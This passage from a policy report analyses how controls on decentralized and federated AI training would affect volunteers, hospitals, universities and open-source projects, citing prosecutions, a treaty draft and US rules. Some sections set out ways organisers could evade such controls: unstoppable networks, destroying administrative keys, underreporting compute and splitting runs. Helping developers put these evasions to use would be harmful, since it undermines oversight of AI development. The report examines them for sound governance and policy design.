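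The treaty draft could weaken this protection because it treats any unauthorised development above its limits as aimed at creating superintelligence. That presumption makes sense between states, which can investigate what happens on their territory. A national law that applied it to individuals would turn knowledge-based liability into something close to strict liability.

The outcomes for the other parties in this case differ just as much:

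| Standard | Employer whose network the volunteer used | Author of the training software | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Liable, if the rule covers hosts | Liable for every prohibited use of the code, if the rule covers authors | Liable |
| Negligence | Probably not liable without a warning | Probably not liable for general-purpose code | Liable for failing to count operations |
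| Knowledge | Liable for allowing it to continue after notice | Liable for helping this run after learning of it | Liable, since the organisers planned the run |

### David McOwen and permission to use a machine

The best-known prosecution over volunteer computing was for alleged offenses against the owner of the computers, not for the project itself. In early 1999, David McOwen, a technician at DeKalb Technical College in Georgia, installed a distributed.net program on college computers. The program used their idle time in a public contest to break an encryption key. The college suspended McOwen in January 2000, and he resigned. In 2001 the state charged him with one count of computer theft and seven of computer trespass, which together carried up to 120 years in prison, according to Harrison (2001).

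McOwen pleaded guilty to all eight felony counts in January 2002. His sentence was one year of probation on each count, $2,100 in restitution and 80 hours of community service away from computers (Georgia Attorney General, *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case*, 2002). *Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case* (Bonisteel, 2002) reports that Georgia's First Offender Act would spare him a criminal record. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the state would have struggled to prove that McOwen knew he lacked permission, but because of the plea, no jury decided the question.

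The state's damage estimate shows how easily a small contribution can lead to a large claim. The state priced the network traffic at 59 cents a second. It claimed 415,000 dollars, according to distributedcomputing.info's *Distributed Computing Project Politics*. At that price, the claim corresponds to about eight days of traffic. The restitution was about half a percent of the amount claimed.

Nobody accused distributed.net of breaking the law, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center was issuing press releases about its own part in the same contest when DeKalb suspended McOwen. The case is therefore good evidence that a volunteer can face severe charges for using an employer's computers without clear permission, but it does not help a court decide whether someone who used their own computer is responsible for what a project did with the results.

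### Roman Storm and the control of published software

The case against Roman Storm bears more directly on software authors. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot trace payments. Users keep control of their funds throughout. Prosecutors alleged that Storm knowingly helped criminals conceal more than a billion dollars, including money that North Korean hackers had stolen.

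Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* sets out the three counts and how the jury decided them in August 2025:

| Charge | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to launder money | He helped criminals hide stolen funds | No verdict |
| Conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business | Tornado Cash transmitted money without the required licence | Guilty |
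| Conspiracy to violate sanctions | He kept operating it after the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 | No verdict |

Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn the conviction for lack of legally sufficient evidence. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that she heard the arguments in April 2026 but did not rule. Prosecutors had asked for a retrial on the other two counts in October. Because the one conviction was still in doubt at the April hearing, anyone relying on the case would need to check for later rulings.

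The two sides disagreed mainly about control. Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* summarises the defence's position that Storm wrote open-source code and did not control the program once it was running. Prosecutors replied that he had kept working on the service and profited from the laundering. One prosecutor also implied that users might be liable if Tornado Cash had mixed their money with criminal funds. This was only an argument in court, but a similar argument about a training network would apply to every volunteer whose update the coordinator had averaged with the others.

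Storm's position is closer to a coordinator's than to an ordinary programmer's. He is accused of continuing to work on a running service after specific crimes had become public. A researcher who publishes a new averaging method usually has no such relationship with its users. The laws also differ, since AI training has no equivalent of a licence to transmit money.

Courts have less difficulty when someone clearly runs a service. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated a mixer that held its users' bitcoin. His appeal concerned venue and whether the evidence linked him to the service. Participants have also won cases. *MIT Brothers Beat 'First Of Its Kind' $25M Crypto Heist Case* (Villani, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for two brothers in November 2026 because prosecutors had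 not shown that they used lies or deception to obtain $25 million. The brothers had run machines in the Ethereum network, but the charges concerned their own trades, not the network's conduct.

Congress has considered protecting software authors. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which the House included in a larger bill, the CLARITY Act, would stop regulators from treating developers as money transmitters if they cannot move users' funds on their own. The House passed the CLARITY Act by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, but it failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when a procedural vote of 49 to 50 fell short of the required 60. MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026) attributes the disagreement to ethics rules, illicit finance and interest payments on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar). Andy Barr, a senator-elect,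 wants regulators to use the bill as a blueprint and still calls for protecting developers.

Agency rules would protect developers less reliably than a statute. Ullman and Wastler (2026), in *The CLARITY Act Stalls in the Senate*, note that courts or later officials can reverse such rules more easily and that the rules cannot override state law to the same extent. McOwen's prosecutors relied on a Georgia statute, so a promise from a federal agency would not have helped him.

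A similar test could work for AI training if liability depended on whether a person could start, enlarge or stop the run. This would exempt BOINC's developers, who cannot do any of these to a project, but cover the research group that runs the project's server. It would also exempt developers of general-purpose frameworks unless they helped to run a particular network. Maintainers of shared code might still want separate protection, such as the lighter duties that EU law gives open-source stewards.

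### Why internet providers are usually immune

Internet providers already have protection of this kind. Since 1998, American copyright law has shielded providers that merely carry traffic, if someone else starts the transmission and the provider neither chooses the recipients nor changes the content. The EU's Digital Services Act protects providers under similar conditions and covers unlawful content generally, though authorities may still order a provider to end a specific violation. The American rule covers only copyright, so a law on AI training would need its own protective clause.

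The US Supreme Court took a similar approach outside copyright in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack simply by offering the same services to everyone, even though they knew Islamic State supporters used them. An internet provider that carries a training run's encrypted updates knows much less than those companies did.

Volunteers could not rely on an immunity for carriers, because their machines alter the data they receive before returning it. Their best protection is the knowledge test, under which ignorance is a defence even if they played an active role.

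### How exposure would reach hospitals and employers

A liability rule could burden a hospital even if it is never prosecuted. The risk would first appear in the contract that sets up a federation. A coordinator with new legal duties would probably ask each member to promise that its part of the training was lawful and to cover any losses if it was not. Many American state universities cannot legally make an open-ended promise to cover losses, so negotiations could stall even when nobody expected a violation.

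Insurance could cause a second delay. Policies commonly exclude deliberate crimes, and many legal systems do not let insurers pay criminal fines. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard wording for excluding harm from generative AI, so a hospital that fine-tunes a language model might have to ask whether its policy covers the project. The ethics committee might wait for the lawyers and insurers before approving the study, or require a new application if the coordinator's duties changed.

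Small increases in caution add up in a large federation. If each of 71 hospitals had a 2% chance of declining because of liability, the chance that all would take part is

$$0.98^{71} \approx 24\%.$$

The federation would lose only one or two members on average and could usually continue. But for a rare tumour, a missing hospital may hold some of the few suitable scans.

Volunteers would be most likely to notice the change at work. An employer that might be liable as a host has little to gain from allowing Folding@home and could avoid the risk by banning all donated computing. BOINC's 25,000 active participants have 131,000 computers, about five each, so many of them are probably in offices and universities. Owners of home computers would face no such ban, but seeing a warning about criminal liability during installation might put them off.

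The evidence that people would withdraw is uneven. After the McOwen case, distributedcomputing.info urged volunteers to get permission, preferably in writing, before using other people's computers. This was arguably good advice, but it does not show that people left. Barbereau and colleagues, who consulted 15 experts from health, finance and energy, say that unanswered questions about who controls the server hinder the adoption of federated learning. They do not attribute this to fear of prosecution.

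Cryptocurrency provides better evidence of withdrawal. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, the code-hosting site GitHub removed the project's code and suspended contributors' accounts. It restored the code a few weeks later, after the Treasury explained that people could publish it. In 2024, the French company ACINQ announced that it would withdraw its bitcoin wallet, Phoenix, from American app stores, days after prosecutors charged the developers of another bitcoin wallet. ACINQ said it was unsure whether its kind of service needed a licence. Phoenix returned in 2025, shortly after the Justice Department said it would stop pursuing such services for their users' conduct.

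Uncertainty alone made these companies withdraw, and official clarification seems to have brought them back. Both had commercial interests and legal advice, so volunteers and hospitals might react differently. The effect on AI networks is still a prediction. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), for example, suggests that unclear liability may deter people from adopting collectively governed systems but reports no cases in which it has. There also appears to be no documented case of a hospital leaving a federation, or a volunteer leaving BOINC, because of a proposed control on AI training.

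### When there may be nobody else to hold responsible

Supporters of liability for participants have a serious argument, because some designers want networks that no single person can stop. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) describes a network with no central server that would pay contributors with shares in the model, in proportion to their computation. No group of participants could extract a complete copy of the model. Long, who works at Pluralis, acknowledges that nobody could halt such a model alone, but argues that open and widely shared development is still safer than development by a few companies.

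Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralized network could leave "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Organisers might want this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that the owner of an AI agent could hide behind anonymous companies or a decentralized network. An authority that cannot find an organiser may see the participants within its borders as the only people it can hold responsible.

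Even so, before a run can start, someone must decide the model's design and size, select the data and write the program that contributors install. In Long's network, someone must also design the system that allocates shares. Most existing training networks still have some central coordination, so an authority should usually be able to find these people. A law could leave volunteers out and require whoever makes these choices to count the operations, stay below the limit and be able to stop the run.

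However, a duty that depends on control creates a loophole. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. An organiser could start a training network, destroy the administrative keys and claim to have no power over it. A rule can close this loophole by making it an offence to launch a run that could exceed the limit if there is no way to stop it. This would prohibit Long's design above that limit, a real loss to people who value networks that no company or government can switch off.

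The rule would still fail against an organiser who was anonymous or abroad. In that case, an authority could publish the project's name and make participants liable if they were still taking part after, say, 14 days. The authority should send this notice through the project's software where possible, since many volunteers never visit its website. A volunteer who left in time would not be liable. Hospitals, BOINC participants and phone users would have no duty unless the authority named their project.

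Payment should count only as evidence of what a participant knew. A rule based on payment alone would also cover BOINC volunteers who earn a cryptocurrency called Gridcoin for ordinary scientific work. But contributors who own part of a model have more reason to ask what it is, and courts may see them as business partners. In 2024 a federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that large investors in Lido, a cryptocurrency network without a formal company, were partners and could be liable for its debts.

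Liability for participants can also undermine other controls, such as rewards for whistleblowers. Rahman favours these rewards because a dispersed operation needs many people, any of whom might report it. Under strict liability, a volunteer who reported a suspicious run would be confessing to an offence. Participants who report promptly should therefore have immunity for what they contributed before they knew of the violation.

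A notice to participants would not stop a network whose members were determined to continue. If half of the 10,000 volunteers in the worked case left, the rest could finish in roughly twice the time, and volunteers in other countries might ignore the notice. Strict liability might also fail to deter foreign participants, and it would punish even volunteers who left as soon as they learned what the project was doing.

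## Registration and reporting by university clusters and open-source projects

Registration and reporting rules affect every owner of a cluster above a certain size, including those not suspected of wrongdoing, whereas liability rules affect people after an unlawful run. Who must register and report depends on how a cluster is defined. As worded, the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100s would cover many university departments, some hospital federations and probably Folding@home, as well as companies.

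### The treaty draft's definition of a cluster

Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (or more memory). Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
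- They work together over a network.

The capacity limit applies to the sum of the chips' rated speeds. It is set at the speed of 16 H100s, each rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which comes to $16 \times 989 = 15{,}824$ trillion. (MIRI has also published it as 15,840, which rounds each chip up to 990.) By rated speed, 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards exceed the limit, although it takes about a hundred to match 16 H100s in actual training. A university could easily have 48 in a computer graphics teaching lab.

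Whether gaming cards count depends on the definition of an AI chip, which is hard to apply. It starts with chips "designed primarily for AI computations", which would exclude most gaming cards. But it then lists graphics processors in general and the small AI processors found in phones, and adds that other hardware may count if people can repurpose it for AI. The commentary says there is no clear line. Any chips that someone could configure for AI need monitoring once their total capacity exceeds the limit, so a drafter should assume gaming cards count.

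The first condition, being in the same place, applies regardless of who owns the chips or whether they are connected. One of the draft's examples is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. If the physics, chemistry and computer science departments each kept one such server in a shared machine room, they would have a covered cluster even if they never worked together. Two servers would be exactly at the limit and so not covered, but a single gaming laptop in the next office would put the building over the limit. Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend this, but a department could not tell whether it had to register without knowing what its neighbours owned.

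MIRI chose 25 gigabits a second for the second condition because almost no home or ordinary workplace has an internet connection that fast. But the draft applies the figure to the combined bandwidth of all the connections between machines, so twenty-six office computers with one-gigabit connections would exceed it. Many research universities also have 100-gigabit links to national research networks, so two distant clusters could count as one without sharing a job. Counting only the bandwidth between machines that work on the same job would avoid both results.

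The third condition covers federated learning as well as decentralized training. If each of the 71 hospitals in the brain tumour study used one H100, their federation would have more than four times the permitted capacity. Phone keyboards might qualify too. A round of 6,500 phones would reach the limit if each phone were rated at 2.4 trillion operations a second, and recent high-end phones are faster than that. Neither activity comes near the treaty's thresholds for training runs, but the cluster limit applies to the chips' total capacity, however little of it their owners use.

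| Case | Rated capacity (trillion operations a second) | Multiple of the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 7,912 | 0.5 | Outside |
| Three such servers in one building | 23,736 | 1.5 | Inside |
| One server with eight B200s | About 18,000 | 1.1 | Inside |
| Fifty RTX 4090s in a teaching room | 16,500 | 1.04 | Inside |
| Folding@home at its 2020 peak | 2,400,000 | About 150 | Inside, if independent tasks count as working together |

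A research group that replaced the eight H100s in its server with eight B200s, the next generation of the chip, would move from outside the definition to inside it.

Folding@home is the hardest case. The multiple of 150 is only rough because the project uses 32-bit arithmetic, but the main difficulty is deciding whether its machines work "together". A strict official could say that they do, because one server assigns all the tasks, the tasks serve one scientific purpose, and later tasks build on earlier results. The arguments against this are that no machine needs anything from another while it calculates, and that the treaty's aim is to control AI development. That aim does not settle the question, because the draft also lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster, including those that mostly forecast the weather.

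Limiting the third condition to chips that exchange updates or intermediate results while training the same model would remove the doubt. This would exclude Folding@home and nearly all of BOINC but still include the Agora and Covenant-72B runs. It would not exclude hospital federations or phone keyboards, which do exchange updates.

### What registration would involve

The draft treaty places the duties on governments, but cluster owners would have to supply most of the information. A government would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find all covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register, which the government must update at least every 90 days, lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available and how they are connected. Any planned transfer of chips requires 14 days' notice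 and the approval of the treaty's technical body. A broken chip counts as a working one until that body certifies its destruction, and nobody may resell its parts without permission.

A large university computing centre could keep its hardware on site if it accepted continuous monitoring. A smaller one might have to move its servers to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. Their view is reasonable for a group that trains models on public text, but less so for a hospital that keeps patient records on its own premises or a laboratory whose server processes several terabytes a day from a nearby microscope.

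Repairs would also take longer. Returning a failed card to the manufacturer counts as a transfer, so a university might wait more than two weeks for approval before it could send the card. The draft's emergency exception covers only safety and security, so a doctoral student's deadline would not qualify. Passing old cards on to smaller laboratories, as universities often do, would need the same approval.

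Read literally, the transfer rule applies to every AI chip, even those outside covered clusters, so a student would need approval to sell a gaming card. The commentary shows that this is a drafting slip. It says governments should make reasonable efforts to watch sales above one H100-equivalent and that the draft stops short of registering all loose chips. Limiting the transfer rule to chips in covered clusters would make the text consistent with the commentary.

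Registration would force Folding@home to close, because the draft requires every covered cluster to be in a declared facility that inspectors can reach, and the project's volunteers keep their graphics cards in hundreds of thousands of homes. Even if the cards could stay there, the project would have to collect volunteers' addresses and the cards' serial numbers for a register that would be out of date within hours.

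The third condition would probably catch open networks before secret ones. Folding@home publishes its total computing speed on its website, while MIRI acknowledges that an evader whose small site was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger.

### Restrictions on research methods

A university that studies AI training methods would face further limits even if it owned no cluster. The draft restricts research on general training methods that would greatly improve AI systems or reduce the computation they need, and on decentralized training methods that could allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

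Much research on federated learning falls between these categories. A method that compresses model updates helps both a rural hospital with a slow connection and an unlawful network. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish anything it prohibited, so a prohibition could end a doctoral project halfway through.

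Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP must be reported and may use only methods on an approved list. The student with the three-billion-parameter model, whose run would slightly exceed $10^{22}$ FLOP, could therefore test a new training method only on a smaller model. The student would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the training facility. A decentralized run has no such facility, so a project like INTELLECT-1 could not meet this requirement.

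### What the United States proposed

Government proposals have set much higher limits. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from anyone who planned a training run above $10^{26}$ operations or acquired a very large cluster. The proposed rule would cover clusters whose machines have data-centre connections of more than 300 gigabits a second and whose maximum speed exceeds $10^{20}$ operations a second, roughly the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s (Federal Register, 2024).

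Folding@home would have been outside the rule at any size, because a cluster had to meet both conditions and home internet connections are not data-centre networking. The same wording would also have missed decentralized training, so a drafter who wants to control such training cannot simply copy the American definition.

The proposal had no exemption for universities or open-source projects. It covered individuals as well as companies, and it defined a company to include academic institutions, research centres and any group of people "organized in some manner". Universities and open-source projects would have avoided reporting only because they fell below the thresholds. Princeton's 300 H100s, for example, have about 0.3% of the speed that would have triggered a report. The bureau planned to update the thresholds over time, and if it had lowered them far enough, universities would have had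 to report without any other change to the rule.

The chip-export rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 made allowance for research. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers, with no import restrictions for the United States and 18 close partners. Buyers in most other countries could order the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The White House expected this to cover most orders from universities and medical institutions. The rule's controls on model weights applied only to closed models, so they did not restrict open-source projects.

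| Rule | Where the duty or restriction begins | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft | More than 16 H100s | Proposal |
| 2025 chip-export framework | Orders above about 1,700 H100s a year, in most countries outside the top tier | Withdrawn before most of it took effect |
| 2024 reporting proposal | About 100,000 H100s | Apparently never adopted |

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Export policy has since focused on particular chips and destinations. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes rules from January 2026 that made it easier to license certain chips for China and put a 25% tariff on covered chips imported for customers outside the United States. The tariff might make chips more expensive for a university abroad, but it would not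 require the university to register anything.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the reporting proposal as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The executive order behind the proposal ended two months later.

### Identifying the customers of a cluster

A third American proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), concerned the people who use computers rather than those who own them. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have had up to a year to comply, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

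The proposal was aimed at commercial cloud companies, but it might have covered universities too. The 2021 executive order behind it defines cloud services broadly enough to include free ones. A university that lets outside researchers run their own programs on its cluster offers a very similar service. It is less clear whether the university's own students would count as customers.

Industry objected mainly to the work the rule would require. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that a provider can't reliably tell which customers are foreign without collecting information from all of them, including Americans. It also complained that the rule offered no safe harbour to providers who tried to comply. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, argued that reporting customers' names, addresses and payment details would conflict with the Stored Communications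 Act, which generally requires legal process before a provider hands over such records.

Universities would face a similar conflict with the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which restricts the disclosure of student records without consent. A log of a student's work on the university's cluster could well be such a record. A reporting rule could avoid most of this conflict by requiring universities to report the number of users and the size of large runs, and to provide names only when an investigation needs them.

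The bureau received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021, and some of them changed the proposal. Several asked for flexibility, and the 2024 text let providers adapt their checks to their size and risk. It also let a provider apply for an exemption if it had a good programme against abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* raises the option of obtaining that exemption through a consortium. This could suit universities, since a small college could join a shared programme instead of writing its own. Other commenters had opposed any exemption, and some doubted that the rule would work, because skilled attackers know how to get around identity checks. The bureau does not appear to have adopted a final version.

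In March 2025, the university technology association EDUCAUSE and four other higher education bodies commented on proposed federal contracting rules for sensitive but unclassified information. Their objections give some idea of what universities would ask for in a rule on clusters. According to EDUCAUSE's *Proposed CUI Rules for Federal Contracting* (2025), they feared that changed definitions would impose unnecessary security requirements on fundamental research. They also objected to making contractors responsible for identifying information that the government had failed to mark. A cluster rule could cause the same two problems if it covered ordinary experiments and left each university to work out which ones an authority might care about.

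Open-source groups have asked that publishing code should not by itself create duties. GitHub, Hugging Face and four other organisations made this request to EU lawmakers in 2023, and the final AI Act contains some exemptions for open-source developers. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for a technology think tank, objects to the American proposal's use of computing thresholds to trigger reporting, though a high threshold is the simplest protection for a small project.

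### Hours and money

The bureau estimated that its reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined. It expected between zero and 15 companies, all large technology firms, to exceed the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's work.

This total was low because the rule covered few companies, though the form itself was fairly demanding. A company would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything else. After a quarter with something to report, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that nothing had changed. If each of 1,000 university clusters required 333 hours of reporting work, the total would be 333,000 hours.

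Registration under the treaty might take less time than that. Suppose a university has three H100 servers. It spends 40 hours on the first inventory and 8 hours on each of four updates, and it handles ten repairs or moves at 3 hours each. That makes

$$40 + 4 \times 8 + 10 \times 3 = 102\ \text{hours}$$

in the first year. At 75 dollars an hour the cost is about 7,700 dollars, or 1% of what the servers cost. These are guesses, but they would have to be far too low before paperwork became the main expense. Hosting inspectors, moving servers and waiting for approval would probably cost a university much more, and the bureau's estimate offers no guide to those costs because its rule required none of them.

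The bureau acknowledged that identity checks would cost at least some cloud providers money, and most of those who commented in 2021 expected the cost to be substantial. Providers normally asked new customers only for an email address and a means of payment. Small resellers would have had the most trouble, but Miller & Chevalier point out that these resellers could adopt their supplier's identification programme by agreement.

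### A shared cluster with hundreds of users

The staff who run a university cluster can register its hardware fairly easily, because they know what they bought and where it is. Reporting training runs is harder, because the scheduling software records who used which chips and for how long, but not whether the job was training or whether it continued an earlier run. Many clusters limit a job to a few days, so a long training run may appear in the records as a dozen separate jobs, and usually only the researcher knows that they belong together.

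The staff could still rule out most users automatically. An H100 running at full rated speed takes 117 days, or about 2,800 chip-hours, to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP. A student's three-day job on eight H100s uses 576 chip-hours, so that job alone cannot reach the threshold, whatever it computed. The cut-off should be halved for 8-bit training, which is up to twice as fast on these chips, because the treaty draft counts operations in whichever way gives the larger total.

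A workable division of labour follows from this:

1. The computing centre registers the hardware and adds up each project's chip-hours.
2. When a project approaches the cut-off, the system asks its lead researcher whether the jobs form one training run.
3. The researcher estimates the total computation and describes the model.
4. The university's research compliance office files any report, so that no student has to deal with the authority alone.

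Hundreds of users would then never have to fill out a form. The arrangement relies on honest answers in the second step, as any report of this kind does, but an authority could at least use the centre's records to decide where to look.

National programmes often give researchers time on clusters at other universities, so one training run might use three clusters and stay below the cut-off at each. Only the lead researcher can add up the total, so the lead researcher, not the centres, should be responsible for doing so.

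### Foreign students and collaborators

More than half of computer science doctoral students at American universities hold temporary visas, so a rule about foreign users would affect a large part of the field. The executive order behind the customer-identification proposal treats anyone located in the United States as a US person. A collaborator in Paris would be a foreign customer, while a student from India would not be one on campus but might become one by logging in from India during the summer.

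Universities already verify people's identity when they enrol or hire them, so checking every user's documents would mostly repeat that work. Shared login systems let researchers use their home university's account at other institutions, often in other countries. A rule could accept that login as proof of identity, much as it would have let resellers rely on their suppliers' checks. The cluster's staff would then need to check documents only for outside users without such an account.

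Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person can count as a "deemed export" and require a licence, even if both people are in the same room. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use this rule to contain restricted AI research. Fundamental research that universities intend to publish is generally exempt, but the exemption would not cover research that the treaty barred them from publishing. A supervisor might then need a licence to discuss a training method with a foreign student, and the easiest way to avoid the risk would be to take on fewer of them. Universities would be unlikely to announce that they were doing this, so an authority might never notice.

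The treaty would treat collaborators differently depending on their country. Its commentary says people in countries outside the treaty could still use monitored chips remotely, but the parties could withdraw this access. A climate researcher could then lose an account on a foreign cluster because of a decision by a government they had no influence over.

### Open-source projects with no legal entity

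Many open-source projects consist of a code repository, a chat group and a few people who have never met. The 2024 reporting proposal would have covered such a group if it was large enough, because the group was organised in some manner. The proposal had no rule for which member had to file the report. If nobody filed, an authority could have picked any member in the United States, including someone who had only corrected the documentation.

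Some projects have a fiscal sponsor, a non-profit that holds their money and signs contracts for them. A sponsor could file reports if the project told it about training runs in advance, but it might charge for the service or refuse the responsibility. For a project without a sponsor, the duty to report could fall on whoever starts the training run and can change its size, which is the same test of control used for liability. That person or group knows the number of parameters ($N$) and the amount of text in tokens ($D$), and can calculate the total compute with $6ND$ in a minute.

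Registering the cluster is much harder than reporting the run. In a decentralized project nobody possesses all the machines, and they come and go. The Agora run lasted 40 days, so it could have started and finished between two of the treaty's 90-day updates. Its 330 machines would have exceeded the cluster limit if they averaged a twentieth of an H100 each, which even a modest gaming card provides. No contributor could have listed the other 329. The coordinator could have reported the model's size, a running total of operations and the number of machines without knowing where the machines were. An authority that also required their serial numbers and addresses would in effect prohibit the project.

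## Choosing an exemption: by size, purpose, institution or approved project

Registration applies to everyone who owns enough hardware, including many universities and open projects, most of which the rules must then exempt. Whistleblower programmes and investigations of large purchases start with evidence about a particular operation, so they rarely involve bystanders and hardly need exemptions. A drafter should consider these controls first.

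### Controls that rarely reach bystanders

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden people who are not doing distributed training.

| Countermeasure | Burden on others | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Rahman's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | Extreme | High | Low | Against |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Medium | Very low | Very low | Against |
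| Registry of chips, with location checks | Low | High | Medium | In favour |
| Short-notice inspections | Low | Medium | Medium | In favour |
| Memory threshold for clusters | Low | Medium | Medium | In favour |
| Whistleblower programmes | Very low | High | Low | In favour |

These are one author's qualitative judgements, and no survey or cost estimate supports them. They may also leave out part of the burden on hospitals, since members of a federation arguably do distributed training in Rahman's broad sense.

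The extreme rating for bandwidth caps is convincing. In Rahman's simulations, cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second raises the cost of a $10^{25}$ FLOP run from 31 million dollars to 2.8 billion dollars. Federated learning would mostly still work under such a cap, because a hospital could upload a 120-megabyte tumour model in about a minute and a half. The cap would instead burden everyone else's video calls, backups and file transfers.

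Several of the other ratings hold only for certain designs. A registry with location checks deserves its low rating as long as it leaves out consumer cards, as the American bills do. Inspections are a small burden for a commercial data centre, but inspectors at a hospital may want to see patient records, and inspecting a volunteer's graphics card would mean entering someone's home. The medium rating for traffic monitoring looks too low, because a general search would collect records of everyone's communications. The table has no ratings for liability, workload monitoring or expiring licences.

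The very low rating for whistleblower programmes is the most convincing, because they need no new hardware and impose no duties on people with nothing to report. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. A hospital might occasionally have to answer a mistaken report, but that is a small burden compared with registering every server.

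Rahman's argument that a dispersed operation has many potential informants is plausible for the simulated run at $10^{26}$ FLOP, which has 4,706 sites. It is much less plausible at the treaty draft's ban threshold, because the cheapest simulated run above $10^{24}$ FLOP has only two sites with 16 H100s each, which a handful of people could look after. Rewards based on penalties work badly against a volunteer project that cannot pay a fine. A programme that covered such projects would need to pay fixed rewards from public funds.

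Investigating purchases has a similar limit. Rahman puts the hardware for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B at $441 million, and private companies can hardly spend that much without leaving evidence. The two-site run costs $1.6 million, less than Princeton's 300 H100s. An investigator looking for purchases of that size would keep finding universities, though an invoice and a short conversation should settle most of these cases.

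Invoices and reports from insiders are therefore most useful against large, expensive operations. A government that wants to enforce a limit near $10^{24}$ FLOP will probably also want rules that cover owners of ordinary research hardware, and those rules do need exemptions.

### Exempting small training runs

The most common exemption is a size threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, argues that thresholds on training compute let regulators target potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, academic institutions or individual researchers. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training, and a regulator can check it afterwards. The article also warns that compute is only a rough measure of risk, and recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

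A threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP already exempts phone keyboards and medical imaging, provided the rule doesn't count computation that someone else performed toward a person's total. Two existing texts avoid this mistake. One is New York's RAISE Act, a transparency and incident-reporting law for developers of the largest models. Its amended text, Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), defines a frontier model as one that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. But a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, that much computing power. A hospital that fine-tuned someone else's frontier model would therefore probably have no duties under the act.

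The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set the threshold as a proportion instead. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties for it only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. In the earlier example of hospitals fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model, the original training took $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and each pass through the patient records took $1.6 \times 10^{21}$, so the hospitals would need about 330 passes to reach a third.

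Size thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. The law journal article cites an estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. After three years, the same number of operations would then achieve as much as

$$2^{36/9} = 16$$

times as many did at the start. A regulator worried about capability would want to lower the threshold over time, which would gradually remove the exemption from university experiments. A rule that allows such changes should require the regulator to estimate each time how many universities and hospitals a new threshold would add.

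The easiest way to abuse the exemption is to underreport the number of operations used in training. Anyone with a copy of the model can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens is harder to check, so the coordinator could claim a tenth of the true figure. Logs of chip-hours would reveal such a large discrepancy. Together with the chips' rated speed, they set an upper limit on the operations performed, and the coordinator would have to explain a claim far below what the hardware normally achieves. A developer could also split one run into several smaller ones, and preventing that requires separate rules.

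An exemption could instead depend on the number of parameters. A limit of 100 million would spare keyboard models, which have at most about ten million, and the 30-million-parameter tumour model. It would also keep the computation low without a separate count, because a language model of that size would need

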